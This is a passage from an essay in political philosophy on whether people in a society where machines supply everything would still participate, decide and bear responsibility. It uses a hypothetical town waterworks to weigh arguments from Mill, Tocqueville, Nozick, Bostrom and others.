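# Human participation and dependence in an automated society: skills, judgment and responsibility

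## What participation, provision and dependence mean

Human participation in an automated society, a subject in ethics and political philosophy, concerns what people would still decide, do and be responsible for if machines supplied nearly everything they needed. The worry that machines will leave people with nothing to do is old, and for most of its history it was about livelihoods. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would impoverish her subjects, and in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts both episodes. A guaranteed income could in principle secure people's livelihoods, but it would not settle whether people who no longer have to work would still have a say in anything, or whether it would be bad for them if they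 had none.

### One waterworks, three towns

In a hypothetical town, machines run the waterworks. They draw water from the river, add chlorine, find leaks, replace mains, order spare parts and plan next year's spending. The water is clean and cheap. The cases that follow keep all of this the same and vary only what the residents do.

In the *receiving town* they turn on the tap. Few of them could say where the intake is.

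In the *signing town*, the council pays several hundred residents to read and sign the plant's monthly safety report. Nobody acts on the reports. Each report takes effect on the same day whether or not anyone signs it, and the comments that conscientious readers write in the margin go into a file that no person or machine opens.

In the *governing town*, machines draw up the plans, but an elected board of residents sets the priorities, such as whether to replace the old quarter's lead pipes first or build a reservoir against drought. The board can also send a plan back. Twice a year, a crew of residents switches off the control system and runs the water plant by hand, so that the town still has water if the system fails.

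All three towns have *automated provision*, meaning that machines supply goods, services and decisions with little or no human work. For example, a machine supplies a decision when it chooses which water main to dig up first. A town can hand over such decisions long before its residents notice.

*Participation* means taking part in an activity so that one's choices or efforts can change what happens. A board that has approved every plan for ten years may still participate, if a refusal in any of those years would have stopped the plan. The signers go through a procedure every month but don't participate, because whether they sign has no effect on the water.

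*Discretion* is both the authority and the practical ability to decide a matter one way or another, including to refuse. Suppose the governing town's board keeps its legal right to reject a plan, but no member can follow the engineering any longer and the machines offer no alternative. The board then has authority without ability, and its vote gradually becomes more like the signers', although no one has changed the rules.

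A *contribution* is an effect of a person's effort that others rely on and would miss. People often contribute without having much discretion. A worker who follows a checklist on the night shift, for example, contributes a great deal while deciding almost nothing. The emergency crew contributes even in years without an emergency, as a fire brigade does, because the town plans on the crew being there. The signers do *work kept for show*, which is work that continues although its result changes nothing anyone relies on. A drill and a signing session can look much alike from outside, so a later section covers tests for telling them apart.

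*Institution-bearing responsibility* has no settled use. Here it means responsibility for keeping an institution going, which includes setting its purposes, answering for its acts, repairing it and training the people who will take over. A town could have some participation without it. Its residents might choose between two plans on their phones each spring, and their votes would count. But if the water made people ill, none of them would have to explain why, and when the oldest members of the emergency crew retired, none of them would have the job of finding new ones.

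### Ordinary dependence and passive dependence

The receiving town's dependence should look familiar. Hardly anyone today could treat their own tap water, make their own shoes or set their own broken bones. This dependence comes with the division of labour, and few people regard it as a misfortune. How would depending on machines be different?

Ordinary dependence leaves people some recourse. A resident who distrusts the town's water today can ask an engineer or a newspaper to investigate. The town can reject a budget, replace the operator, or bring in water by tanker in a bad year. The dependence is also mutual, since the engineer needs bread, a doctor and teachers for her children. And even if a resident can't run the water plant, the town can find somebody who knows how.

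*Passive dependence* is reliance on a provider by people who can no longer question, refuse, replace or do without it. It comes in degrees. A man with a pacemaker can't do without the device, but he can question his cardiologist and go to a different one, so he isn't passively dependent in any strong sense. The receiving town becomes passively dependent if the last people who understood the plant die, no board has the power to reject a plan, no other supplier exists and the old wells have silted up. This can happen even if the provider is kind and the water is better than ever.

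The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a loss of this kind "enfeeblement". As machines take over the work, people gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, accepts the danger but thinks Russell misidentifies the loss. Rousse argues that people stand to lose the capacity to care, meaning a set of skills that need practice rather than a warm feeling: being struck by something that matters, putting a vague unease into words that others can act on, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. In a town's waterworks, Russell's concern would be that nobody knows how to fix the river intake, while Rousse's would be that somebody notices the river smells odd and doesn't think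 to tell anyone.

Rousse's account also partly explains what it means to bear an institution. Rousse warns that if AI systems take over scheduling, management and communication, people may get out of practice at requesting, promising, assessing, repairing breakdowns and holding one another to account. A water board needs people to do these things if it is to remain a board. However, Rousse's argument is philosophical, with no measurements behind it, and it doesn't account for people who disengage from one institution but stay engaged in others. The residents of the receiving town might care intensely about their children, their choir and their football club, but not about pipes. A town can lose the ability to sustain one institution while its people remain highly engaged elsewhere. The worry becomes serious when this happens to most institutions at once.

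### What makes a life go well

Whether the receiving town is badly off depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean whatever is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of a mere means; clean water is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a division of theories into three families as standard, and the Happier Lives Institute traces this division to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

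The section *Theories of Well-being* in Crisp (2016) defines hedonism as the view that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It separates this view from the psychological claim that people always pursue pleasure, which may well be false. For a hedonist, the three towns differ only in how life in them feels. If the signers enjoy their mornings at the council office and never find out about the file, they lose nothing by the pretence. Participation can still matter as a means to pleasure for people who find idleness boring, but not for those who are bored by board meetings.

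Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. In the usual version, she gets what she wants only if it actually happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. By this standard, a woman in the signing town who signs because she wants to protect her neighbours from bad water doesn't get what she wants, however pleased she is with her work. The receiving town does better if its people want only water from a waterworks. The obvious difficulty is that people may have come to want only what they can get (philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences). This problem comes up again in the discussion of whether a passive population could be flourishing.

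Objective list theories hold that some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. If taking a real part in common affairs belongs on the list, then residents of the receiving town are missing something even if they never feel the lack. Not every list includes it, though, so two philosophers who both reject hedonism can disagree about this town. An objective list theorist must also explain why an item belongs on the list, which is harder when the people concerned say they're fine.

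### No jobs, or no useful effort at all

In the example so far, people could still be of some use at the plant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks in *Deep Utopia* what follows if they couldn't. He supposes that the development of superintelligent machines goes well and leads to a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, sets out the distinction on which the book's argument depends.

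*Shallow redundancy* means that there are no jobs because machines do virtually everything that people used to do for pay. Much of what people do for themselves still has a point, though, such as running to get fit, studying to learn Portuguese, or trying to grow better tomatoes than last year's. Bostrom considers the problem of purpose in such a world relatively superficial. His remedy is a culture of leisure that teaches people to do something with their time.

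*Deep redundancy* means that no effort of any kind is useful, not even effort to improve oneself, because machines can do that too. In the examples Hammerton reports, tiny robots could condition a person's body while she sleeps, and AI-directed brain editing could give her new knowledge and skills without any study. The runner may keep running, but she can no longer say she does it to stay healthy. Bostrom is on the whole optimistic even about this world, for reasons that are part of the case for chosen challenges.

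Many readers will think this too remote to bother with, as Hammerton says. Bostrom defends extreme cases as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator" that breaks a value into its parts. The waterworks example partly supports him. Under shallow redundancy, the governing town's emergency crew does useful unpaid work. Under deep redundancy, a second machine would restart the plant faster and more safely than any crew, and the drill becomes a hobby. So the crew's contribution depends on the possibility that the machines will fail or do what their owners want and the town doesn't. The board is harder to make redundant, because its vote settles who has the authority to decide as well as helping to produce a good plan. A machine might predict which plan the residents would choose, and might even choose more wisely than they do, but it is at least unclear how being better at planning could make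 the vote redundant as a way of settling authority.

### How much work machines do in late 2026

Neither kind of redundancy describes the present, and nobody knows how close the shallow kind is. The fastest-changing evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. When the test was released in October 2025, the best AI agent did as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best at 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, with the runner-up at 21.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The Center says that the score doubles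 every three months, though it can now double only once more before reaching 100%. The projects involve no manual work, no conversation with the client and nothing that runs for months, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tried on a research organisation's everyday tasks met the standard it sets for employees. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption in the United States "widespread but shallow", because within most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Some substitution has begun. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, one American worker in five said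 that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. But automating a task does not necessarily eliminate the job. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet Chicago Booth Review finds them in short supply today, working alongside hundreds of approved AI imaging products.

### Four positions

People who agree on all these facts and definitions can still disagree about the three towns. Some hold that comfort and free choice are enough, so nobody else has grounds to call the lives of the receiving town's people deficient if they are well supplied and free to live as they like. Others hold that a good life requires acting on things that matter, and that a person whose efforts make no difference to anyone lacks something, however content she is. Others argue that people are safer when they are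 needed, because those in power have a reason to listen to people whose work and cooperation they can't do without. And some, including Bostrom, hold that chosen challenges can replace necessary work, so a demanding game or craft could give people most of what jobs once gave them. Some of these positions are compatible. For example, a resident could be happy with a life of comfort and still want somebody in town to know how to open the valves.

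## The case that comfort and free choice are enough

Anyone who thinks people in the receiving town lack something has to explain what they lack and why that is bad for them. Defenders of comfort and free choice doubt that anyone can do this, and they have four main arguments.

### Provision without the work

If well-being is pleasure or satisfied desire, work has only ever been a means to it. A pipe-fitter mends water mains so that his neighbours have water and he has wages, and both matter because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. A machine that mends the mains supplies the same benefits and spares him the effort.

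Standard labour economics has the same structure. Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter*, an essay that opposes this view of work, gives the usual formula, U = f(C, L), where a person's utility U depends on her consumption C and leisure L. Normally she has to give up leisure to earn what she consumes, so she works until another hour's pay is worth less to her than another hour off. If what she consumes is free, she no longer has to give up leisure for it, and she does best with everything she wants and 24 hours of leisure a day.

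The model predicts some behaviour well, such as turning down an extra hour of work at $5 and accepting one at $1,500. But it doesn't show that work is only a burden, because the formula has no term for the work itself. A pipe-fitter who likes his job, or who would hate to be useless, cares about something besides C and L. The hedonist's case therefore depends on people without work feeling at least as good as people with it, which the cash trials and lottery studies covered later address. The desire theorist's case depends on few people strongly wanting to be useful.

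### What most jobs are like

The philosopher Bertrand Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) is the classic case against work. He traces the belief that work is virtuous to the warriors, priests and landowners who lived off other people's labour, since workers who feel a duty to work need less forcing. He illustrates the harm with a pin factory whose men work eight hours a day and make all the pins the world needs. Then somebody invents a way for the same men to make twice as many. Russell argues that it would be sensible for them all to go home after four hours, but in practice they keep working eight, some employers go bankrupt, and half the men lose their jobs. Total leisure is the same either way, but half the men are overworked and the other half have no wages.

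Russell thought city people watched films and football because their jobs used up their energy, and that with more free time they would return to pleasures in which they took an active part. If he was right, how people spend their evenings when tired from work is poor evidence of what they would do if they were rested.

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is structurally bad, meaning that the problem lies in the labour market as a whole and not only in dull or dangerous jobs. He defines work as activity done for an economic reward or in the hope of one. Employers have a great deal of power over their workers' lives. Subcontracting and gig work have replaced many stable jobs, the rewards go disproportionately to a few, and work takes over evenings and weekends. Most workers tell pollsters that they don't feel engaged in their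 work. A worker can escape some of this by finding a better employer, but competition makes it hard for any employer to reform the system alone. Danaher therefore welcomes the end of work, although he worries about what automation does to human agency in the rest of life.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which jobs that were easier to automate tended to be less satisfying, partly because they were more repetitive and less creative. But those studies used data from 2013, and generative AI now writes and draws, so the pattern may no longer hold.

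Neither Russell's argument nor Danaher's fully supports the receiving town. Russell wanted a four-hour day. He accepted that people owe something in return for their board and lodging, and he thought that a man who had worked long hours all his life would be bored if he suddenly stopped. Danaher objects to jobs because of bosses, insecurity and long hours. The governing town's emergency crew faces none of these when it drills two days a year, so his argument doesn't count against the drill.

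The older ideal of leisure doesn't apply to the receiving town either. Perry, in *The Aristobots*, recalls that Aristotle thought a good life required freedom from necessary labour, and that an English gentleman was by definition a man who didn't work for a living. But these men also ran nearly everything. Aristotle wanted citizens to have leisure for politics and philosophy, and society expected the gentleman to take part in public life or manage his estate.

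### Whether surfers should be fed

Many liberal philosophers think the state should be neutral between ways of living. In their view, it may prevent harm and divide resources fairly, but it shouldn't use its power to favour prayer over card games, or work over leisure.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls accepted a version of this but opposed public support for people who choose not to work. Under his theory, institutions should do as much as they can for the worst-off, whom he identifies by their share of goods such as income. Because this seems to reward people who choose not to earn, Rawls proposed counting leisure as one of the goods. He would treat the standard working day of extra leisure they have as equal to what the worst-off workers receive, so people who surf all day off Malibu would have no claim on public funds.

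The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991). He imagines Crazy, who wants a high income and will work hard for it, and Lazy, who would rather have free time. Each has a right to an equal plot of land, but Crazy wants to farm more than his own. If Lazy gives up his plot, Crazy owes him rent, and Lazy can live on that rent without taking anything that Crazy's effort produced. Van Parijs extends the point to other wealth that nobody now alive created, and even to jobs. When there are too few good jobs to go round, each is a scarce asset, and the state may tax the advantage of holding one and share the proceeds among everyone. He argues that paying only those who are willing to work would favour Crazy's way of life over Lazy's.

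In the 1980s, the social theorist Jon Elster objected to an unconditional income, arguing that workers would see it as a way for the lazy to exploit the industrious. Automated provision greatly weakens that objection. If nobody works at the water plant, a surfer who drinks its water isn't living off anyone's labour. People could still argue over who owns the plant, but an owner who doesn't work there either would find it hard to call the surfer a freeloader.

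Neutrality is a rule for governments, though. The town council may not penalise the surfer, but his sister can still think he is wasting his life, and she may be right. People also have to maintain their freedom to choose. Rawls accepted that citizens may have to take part in politics to protect their liberties, even though the state shouldn't teach that politics is the best life. If the surfer can't question or replace whoever supplies him, he has few choices beyond where to surf.

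### Everyone depends on someone

Everybody starts life unable to eat without help, and many people need that help again before they die. The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that political philosophers went wrong by imagining citizens as independent adults who cooperate on equal terms. She writes partly as the mother of Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, doesn't speak, needs constant care, and delights in music and the people she loves. Kittay refuses to regard her daughter's life as worth less than anyone else's. A critic who says the receiving town's people are worth less because they contribute nothing has to say the same of Sesha, small children and many retired people.

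A more careful critic can avoid saying this. How much a person's interests count is a separate question from how well her life is going. Someone with constant migraines counts for as much as anyone else, though her life would go better without them. So a critic can think that taking part in common affairs improves a life without ranking people by how much they take part. She can add that what a person misses depends on what he could have done. Leaving a baby out of public decisions doesn't wrong him, but a capable adult whom nobody ever consults may have lost something. Sesha also contributes in the sense used here, because she gives her family affection that they would miss.

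Disabled people's own political demands also make the comparison harder to use in defence of the receiving town. The independent living movement, which grew up around disabled students in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s, accepted dependence on others and defined independence as control over the help one gets. A woman who can't dress herself is independent in this sense if she chooses her assistant, tells him when to come and can dismiss him. The movement's activists opposed institutions where residents might be warm and well fed but staff decided when they went to bed. Their campaign supports free choice, but it also gives reason to doubt that comfort could make up for the lack of it.

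### The experience machine

If pleasure were all that mattered, a device that produced it directly would be better than any waterworks. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described such a device in 1974 and again in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favours the later version, in which a person enters for the rest of her life. She can experience writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back, and she won't remember having plugged in. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines and offer them to everyone else too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

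Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces Nozick's argument to two premises: plugging into the machine would not be best for a person, and it would be best if hedonism were true. The argument concludes that hedonism is false.

Most people asked about Nozick's 1974 experience machine say they would refuse it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a survey of philosophers, 77% of the 1,642 respondents to this question would refuse or lean that way, and 13% would enter.

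Even if Nozick is right, the receiving town differs from his experience machine because its residents swim in a real river and bring up real children. The signing town is closer to the machine. One of Nozick's reasons for staying out was that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and the well-meaning signers have only the experience. His thought experiment is therefore a stronger argument against giving people pretend work than against giving them none.

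### People who are already plugged in

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, suspected that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. Psychologists call this status quo bias when the preference is irrational. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), he reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now unplug or go back to it. He tested three versions of this scenario, each with 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had never studied philosophy, and they answered as follows.

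| What the student learned about real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Some sources, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, report the 13% as the result of the whole experiment, but the figure comes only from the version in which reality was a prison cell.

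These answers weaken the case for treating people's refusals as evidence that reality has value. If people turned down Nozick's machine simply because they valued contact with reality, most of them should also want to leave a machine they were already in, especially for a fortune in Monaco, but only half did. In Nozick's scenario, reality is also the life people already have, so a refusal could come from attachment to either. De Brigard has kept to his position, and he titled a 2025 chapter on the subject *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

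The experiment is too weak to support that title. With 24 people in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 30% and 70%. As Weijers points out, De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's own scenario, so nobody knows how much the reversal changed their answers. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also notes that status quo bias remains after the reversal but now favors the machine. Given that bias, it is remarkable that half the students who knew nothing about their real lives would give up the only life they remembered.

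Unplugging also means losing everyone one knows. Weijers (2018) tested how much this matters and reported the results in a set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine far more enjoyable than ordinary life, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. In another version, the person's family and friends had all gone into separate machines and would be out of reach whatever she chose. Of the 101 people who read it, 68% said she should accept. Much of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be a wish to stay with particular people.

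Weijers had earlier tried to remove the biases altogether. His respondents advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there than outside. This time 54.5% recommended the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes only 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, and the rest to choosing for a stranger and removing other distractions. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people told him to choose reality. The survey did not offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw, though Rowland found only one of the 73 whose written explanation suggested they would have chosen it. Another problem is that choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure when both lives are equally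 pleasant, so even someone who is nearly certain that hedonism is true might choose it to be safe. Together, the two surveys suggest that many people give reality some weight but would trade it for enough pleasure.

Bramble thinks that findings about choice partly miss Nozick's point. Nozick asked what people would choose only to get them to judge what would be best for them. He wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. Someone might refuse the machine out of squeamishness and still be right that life inside isn't the best life. But squeamishness could also have produced that judgment, as Bramble acknowledges. The experience machine is no longer a quick refutation of hedonism, and defending the receiving town on grounds of neutrality doesn't require hedonism to be true.

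### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used the fable as the model for adaptive preferences. The fox doesn't notice its wants changing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberate self-discipline, such as a Stoic's, and from learning what one likes by trying it. If residents of the receiving town say they have no interest in running anything, the reason might be that they have had nothing to run for decades.

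The economist Amartya Sen has argued that deprivation commonly has this effect. He cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. A government that relied on these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

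Sen's example is convincing because a doctor can examine the widows without asking how they feel. A similar check in the receiving town would find nothing wrong, because its people are healthy, well fed and well housed, and lack only a say. A critic who calls their contentment a worrying kind of adaptation must already believe that having a say is good for them, which is the point in dispute. Adapting is also not always a bad sign. A footballer may accept at thirty that he won't turn professional, for example, and come to love coaching children.

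Defenders of free choice add that the objection would justify paternalism. If officials may disregard what people say they want, they can overrule almost anyone, and they are likely to start with people who already have little power. In a 1999 study of the "disability paradox", the sociologists Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that just over half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing such answers as the result of adaptation. She argues that doing so assumes disability is bad for people, when their testimony is evidence about whether it is.

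Her objection is a good reason not to overrule the receiving town's residents, but the town could still offer them more options. Elster observed that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when people's options change, whereas preferences learned from experience tend to last. The town could therefore open seats on a water board, pay for the training and wait a few years. If the residents who tried it went back to the beach, it would be hard to say that they didn't know their own minds. If most of them stayed, their earlier lack of interest would look more like an adaptive preference. The town wouldn't have to force anyone to take part, but it would have to make the offer while the board still had something to decide and someone who understood the plant was still alive.

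### Whether people with means would become passive

Some people think this worry is unnecessary because free people with means will stay active. Saxena (2026), in *AI Will Not Create a Civilization of Passive Consumers*, points out that people have had intoxicants and escapist entertainment for millennia without civilisation becoming passive. He attributes this to competition among people for status, wealth and partners, and to competition among firms and nations. He expects AI to strengthen these incentives because when machines can carry out plans cheaply, deciding what to do becomes more valuable, and one ambitious person can do what used to take an organisation.

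This assumes that human effort will stay useful. It will as long as people are better than machines at choosing aims and judging results, but not in Bostrom's post-instrumental condition. It also assumes that people who don't compete will lose something they care about, and generous provision is designed to make that loss small. People might still want status, but they could seek it through clothes or surfing as easily as through running a waterworks. Saxena himself expects a split between active innovators and a population that spends more of its time on passive consumption. He describes a "cognitive barrier", below which people see the machine outperform them, defer to it and gradually lose the ability to judge. He thinks many may be unable to get back over it. A civilisation split like this could stay inventive while most of its members decided very little.

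Russell expected people to be active for almost the opposite reason. In his view, security and rest make people curious and good-natured, and pressure wears them out. Even so, he claimed only that "at least one per cent" would turn to public matters. One per cent of a town of 20,000 adults is 200 people, which is plenty for a water board and an emergency crew. A defender of comfort and free choice would not object if the other 19,800 painted, danced or surfed, provided that any of them could join the 200 or vote them out.

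## The case that a good life requires acting on things that matter

A right to join the 200 may be worth little to people who have never run anything. Some critics of the comfortable life predict that the other 19,800 would gradually lose the interest and nerve to use it. Others think that acting on things that matter is itself part of a good life, so the 19,800 would be missing something even if they stayed as sharp and brave as ever. Evidence could support or refute the first claim, but no experiment could settle the second. Writers on this side often make both claims, but a reader can accept either without the other.

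### Mill's good despot

The best-known version of the prediction dates from 1861, when the philosopher John Stuart Mill published *Considerations on Representative Government*. Mill set out to refute a long-standing claim in Britain that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good monarch. For the sake of argument, he granted that the despot makes good laws, appoints the best people, keeps taxes light and fair, and runs every office as well as the country's circumstances allow. Mill thought this a huge concession, because such a king would have to know what was going on in every district and would have only twenty-four hours a day to attend to it. A machine that can watch every valve in town at once doesn't have that problem, and automated provision promises roughly what Mill granted his opponents.

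Even then, he says, one man of superhuman mental activity would be managing a mentally passive people. Three of the four steps in his argument are claims about cause and effect.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Under absolute power, people have no say in their common affairs | True by definition | Nothing |
| Few people think hard about matters on which their thoughts can have no effect | Causal | People without a say who follow public affairs as closely as people with one |
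| People stop caring about those for whom they have nothing to do | Causal | People with no public duties who still make sacrifices for strangers |
| A people shaped in this way can't resist a worse ruler | Causal | A people that lives contentedly under a mild despot and then throws off a cruel one |

Mill's claim that people rarely think hard when their thinking has no effect allows for exceptions. He expects a few scholars to go on studying, officials to know their business and families to manage their own households. But people outside government would know about public affairs only as someone who has never held a tool knows about carpentry. Amateur chess players are a counterexample to the general claim, since they think hard about games that change nothing. The claim is more plausible if it covers only public affairs, because few people study municipal budgets for enjoyment.

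In that form it also poses a problem for democracies. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that most voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote almost never decides a national election. If he was right, giving everyone in the receiving town a vote might not make them think much harder about water. Mill thought that every citizen should, besides voting, at least occasionally hold some public post, however small. He believed that serving on juries and in parish offices educated the English lower middle class in this way.

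Mill bases his claim about caring on a maxim, "The food of feeling is action." He argues that a man with nothing to do for his country won't care about it, and that even love within a family depends on what relatives do for one another. A man in a public post has to weigh interests other than his own, often alongside people with more practice at it, and comes to see himself as one of the public. This is hard to test by comparing active citizens with inactive ones, because people who already care are more likely to volunteer. There are also counterexamples, such as British India, where most Indians had almost no part in government yet many came to care about their country enough to go to prison for it. Mill could answer that they had grievances, whereas a good despot gives people none. His claim would then cover only people who are both excluded and content, like those in the receiving town.

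Mill's main example for the claim about resistance is Rome. He says that the mild despotism of Augustus broke the Romans' spirit, so they put up with the hateful Tiberius. He concludes that in a civilised country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. Rome is poor evidence for this. Augustus took over after decades of civil war between very active citizens, and many Romans must have been sick of fighting. Tiberius also inherited the loyalty of the army, which would have made rebellion dangerous for people of any character.

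Mill's own remarks on education suggest the opposite. He says that any real education makes people want control over their own actions, and he notes that Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. Taiwan's later history fits this, since its people became well educated under decades of authoritarian rule and in 1996 elected their president directly for the first time. So if machines taught the receiving town's children well, Mill should expect some of them to demand a water board as adults.

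### The peoples Mill left out

Mill didn't think everyone was ready for self-government. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and the later chapters of the same book defend British rule in India. He says that some peoples must first learn to obey, and that others are so passive that they would elect their own oppressors. He thought some of these peoples had almost no hope of progress except through a good despot, and that a more civilised nation ruling them should always provide one. He saw no contradiction, because he thought the ideal form of government suited only peoples who could make it work, and that the despot's task was to train the rest.

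This weakens his argument. Some of his evidence for what passivity does to people consists of prejudiced generalisations about "Orientals", whom he calls the most envious people on earth, and these don't support his claim. If despotism dulls people's minds, it should dull Indian minds too, and it is hard to see how it could prepare Indians for self-government. Worse, the exclusion gives any ruler an excuse, because a people that good government had made passive would meet Mill's own test of unfitness. After machines had run the water for fifty years, their owner could truthfully say that no resident was competent to sit on a board, and could cite Mill to justify keeping them all off it.

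The argument is better without the exclusion. None of its causal steps depends on ranking peoples, and if exclusion makes people incompetent, their incompetence is a reason to start training them. Mill also observed that India's rulers answered to British voters, who knew little about the country, and that European settlers could get a hearing in Parliament while millions of Indians could not. A town could have a similar problem if its waterworks answered only to a distant company.

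### Tocqueville's mild despotism

People can also vote themselves into dependence. In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, a chapter in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville describes a kind of power he could not name. It looks after people's security, supplies their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns. It rarely forces anyone to do anything. The citizens live for small comforts, care about their families and friends, and barely notice anybody else. Tocqueville says this power would be like a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children forever.

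Tocqueville thought that government control did its damage mainly through small matters. People whose government gives a few important orders notice only now and then that they aren't free, but a government that settles the details of life gets in everyone's way every day, until they give up using their own will. He thought elections wouldn't cure this, because people who have lost the habit of managing anything will hardly know how to choose a good government, and they go back to being dependent once they have chosen who rules them. A town that let machines arrange everything else and held one binding vote a year on the reservoir would still worry him.

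He predicted much of this from general tendencies in democratic societies, and modern welfare states are a partial test. Sweden provides generously for its citizens, yet 84% of its electorate voted in 2022, and Swedes also hold jobs, sit on local councils and run unions and sports clubs. This suggests that generous provision doesn't by itself make people passive, but we can't infer from it what would happen if machines took over the councils and clubs as well.

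*Greatness and the Machine*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, applies Tocqueville's worry to AI. It imagines a journalist, Elena, who starts by having an assistant summarise long documents and comes to rely on it throughout her work. She files stories faster than ever and her editor is delighted, but her rivals use the same assistant and they all get the same angle. The essay considers the objection that teachers and parents also shape how people think, and nobody calls them tyrants. It answers that a good teacher prepares pupils to set their own questions, while a tutelary power is content to be needed forever. That suggests a useful test of whether Elena, after a year of using the assistant, can do more without it than she could before. Elena is fictional, so her story isn't evidence of how often people end up like her.

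### Acting as part of living well

Suppose all these predictions are false, and the receiving town's residents read widely, love their neighbours and would quickly throw out a tyrant. Would they still be missing something by leaving their common affairs to machines?

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives one reason to think a good life requires action. It defines happiness as activity that exercises human excellences such as courage and good judgment. Having these qualities isn't enough, since a man could have them and sleep through his life. Aristotle compares this to the Olympic Games, where only competitors can win the crown, however strong the spectators are. Yet he ends the book by ranking contemplation above politics, so a resident who spent her days on mathematics might meet his standard without ever thinking about the waterworks.

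Amartya Sen, who used the Calcutta health survey to show how deprivation distorts people's answers, gives a different reason. He separates a person's well-being from her *agency*, her pursuit of any goals she has reason to value, including those that do her no good. A woman who campaigns every evening to replace lead pipes on the far side of town may succeed as an agent even if she ends up tired and poorer. Sen also distinguishes getting a result one values from helping to bring it about. If machines replace the pipes before she starts campaigning, she gets the result but has had no part in it. On this view, agency matters in addition to well-being, so someone could agree that the receiving town's people have a high level of well-being and still regret how little they do.

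Wanting a part in the result can be vain, or worse, as it would be in a mother who cared more about curing her child herself than about the child getting well. But the campaigner can want the pipes replaced above all, be glad that the machines did it, and still feel that something is missing from a life in which somebody else always solves the problem first. Defenders of comfort will say that this is only a feeling and that she'll get over it. Both sides are then appealing to intuitions, and the experience machine surveys give little reason to trust anybody's intuitions very far.

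In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a fuller account of what might be missing. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some product. The process is difficult if it takes enough effort, and competent if the person understands what she is doing and doesn't just get lucky. Bradford thinks much of an achievement's value comes from exercising reason and will. The product may be worthless, so climbing a mountain can be an achievement even if a cable car goes to the top.

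This argument supports taking on hard projects, but gives no special support to those that matter to other people. A surfer who rides a terrifying wave has achieved something by Bradford's standard. To say that he would do better to serve on the water board, one has to add that an achievement is worth more when other people benefit from what it produces.

### The achievement gap

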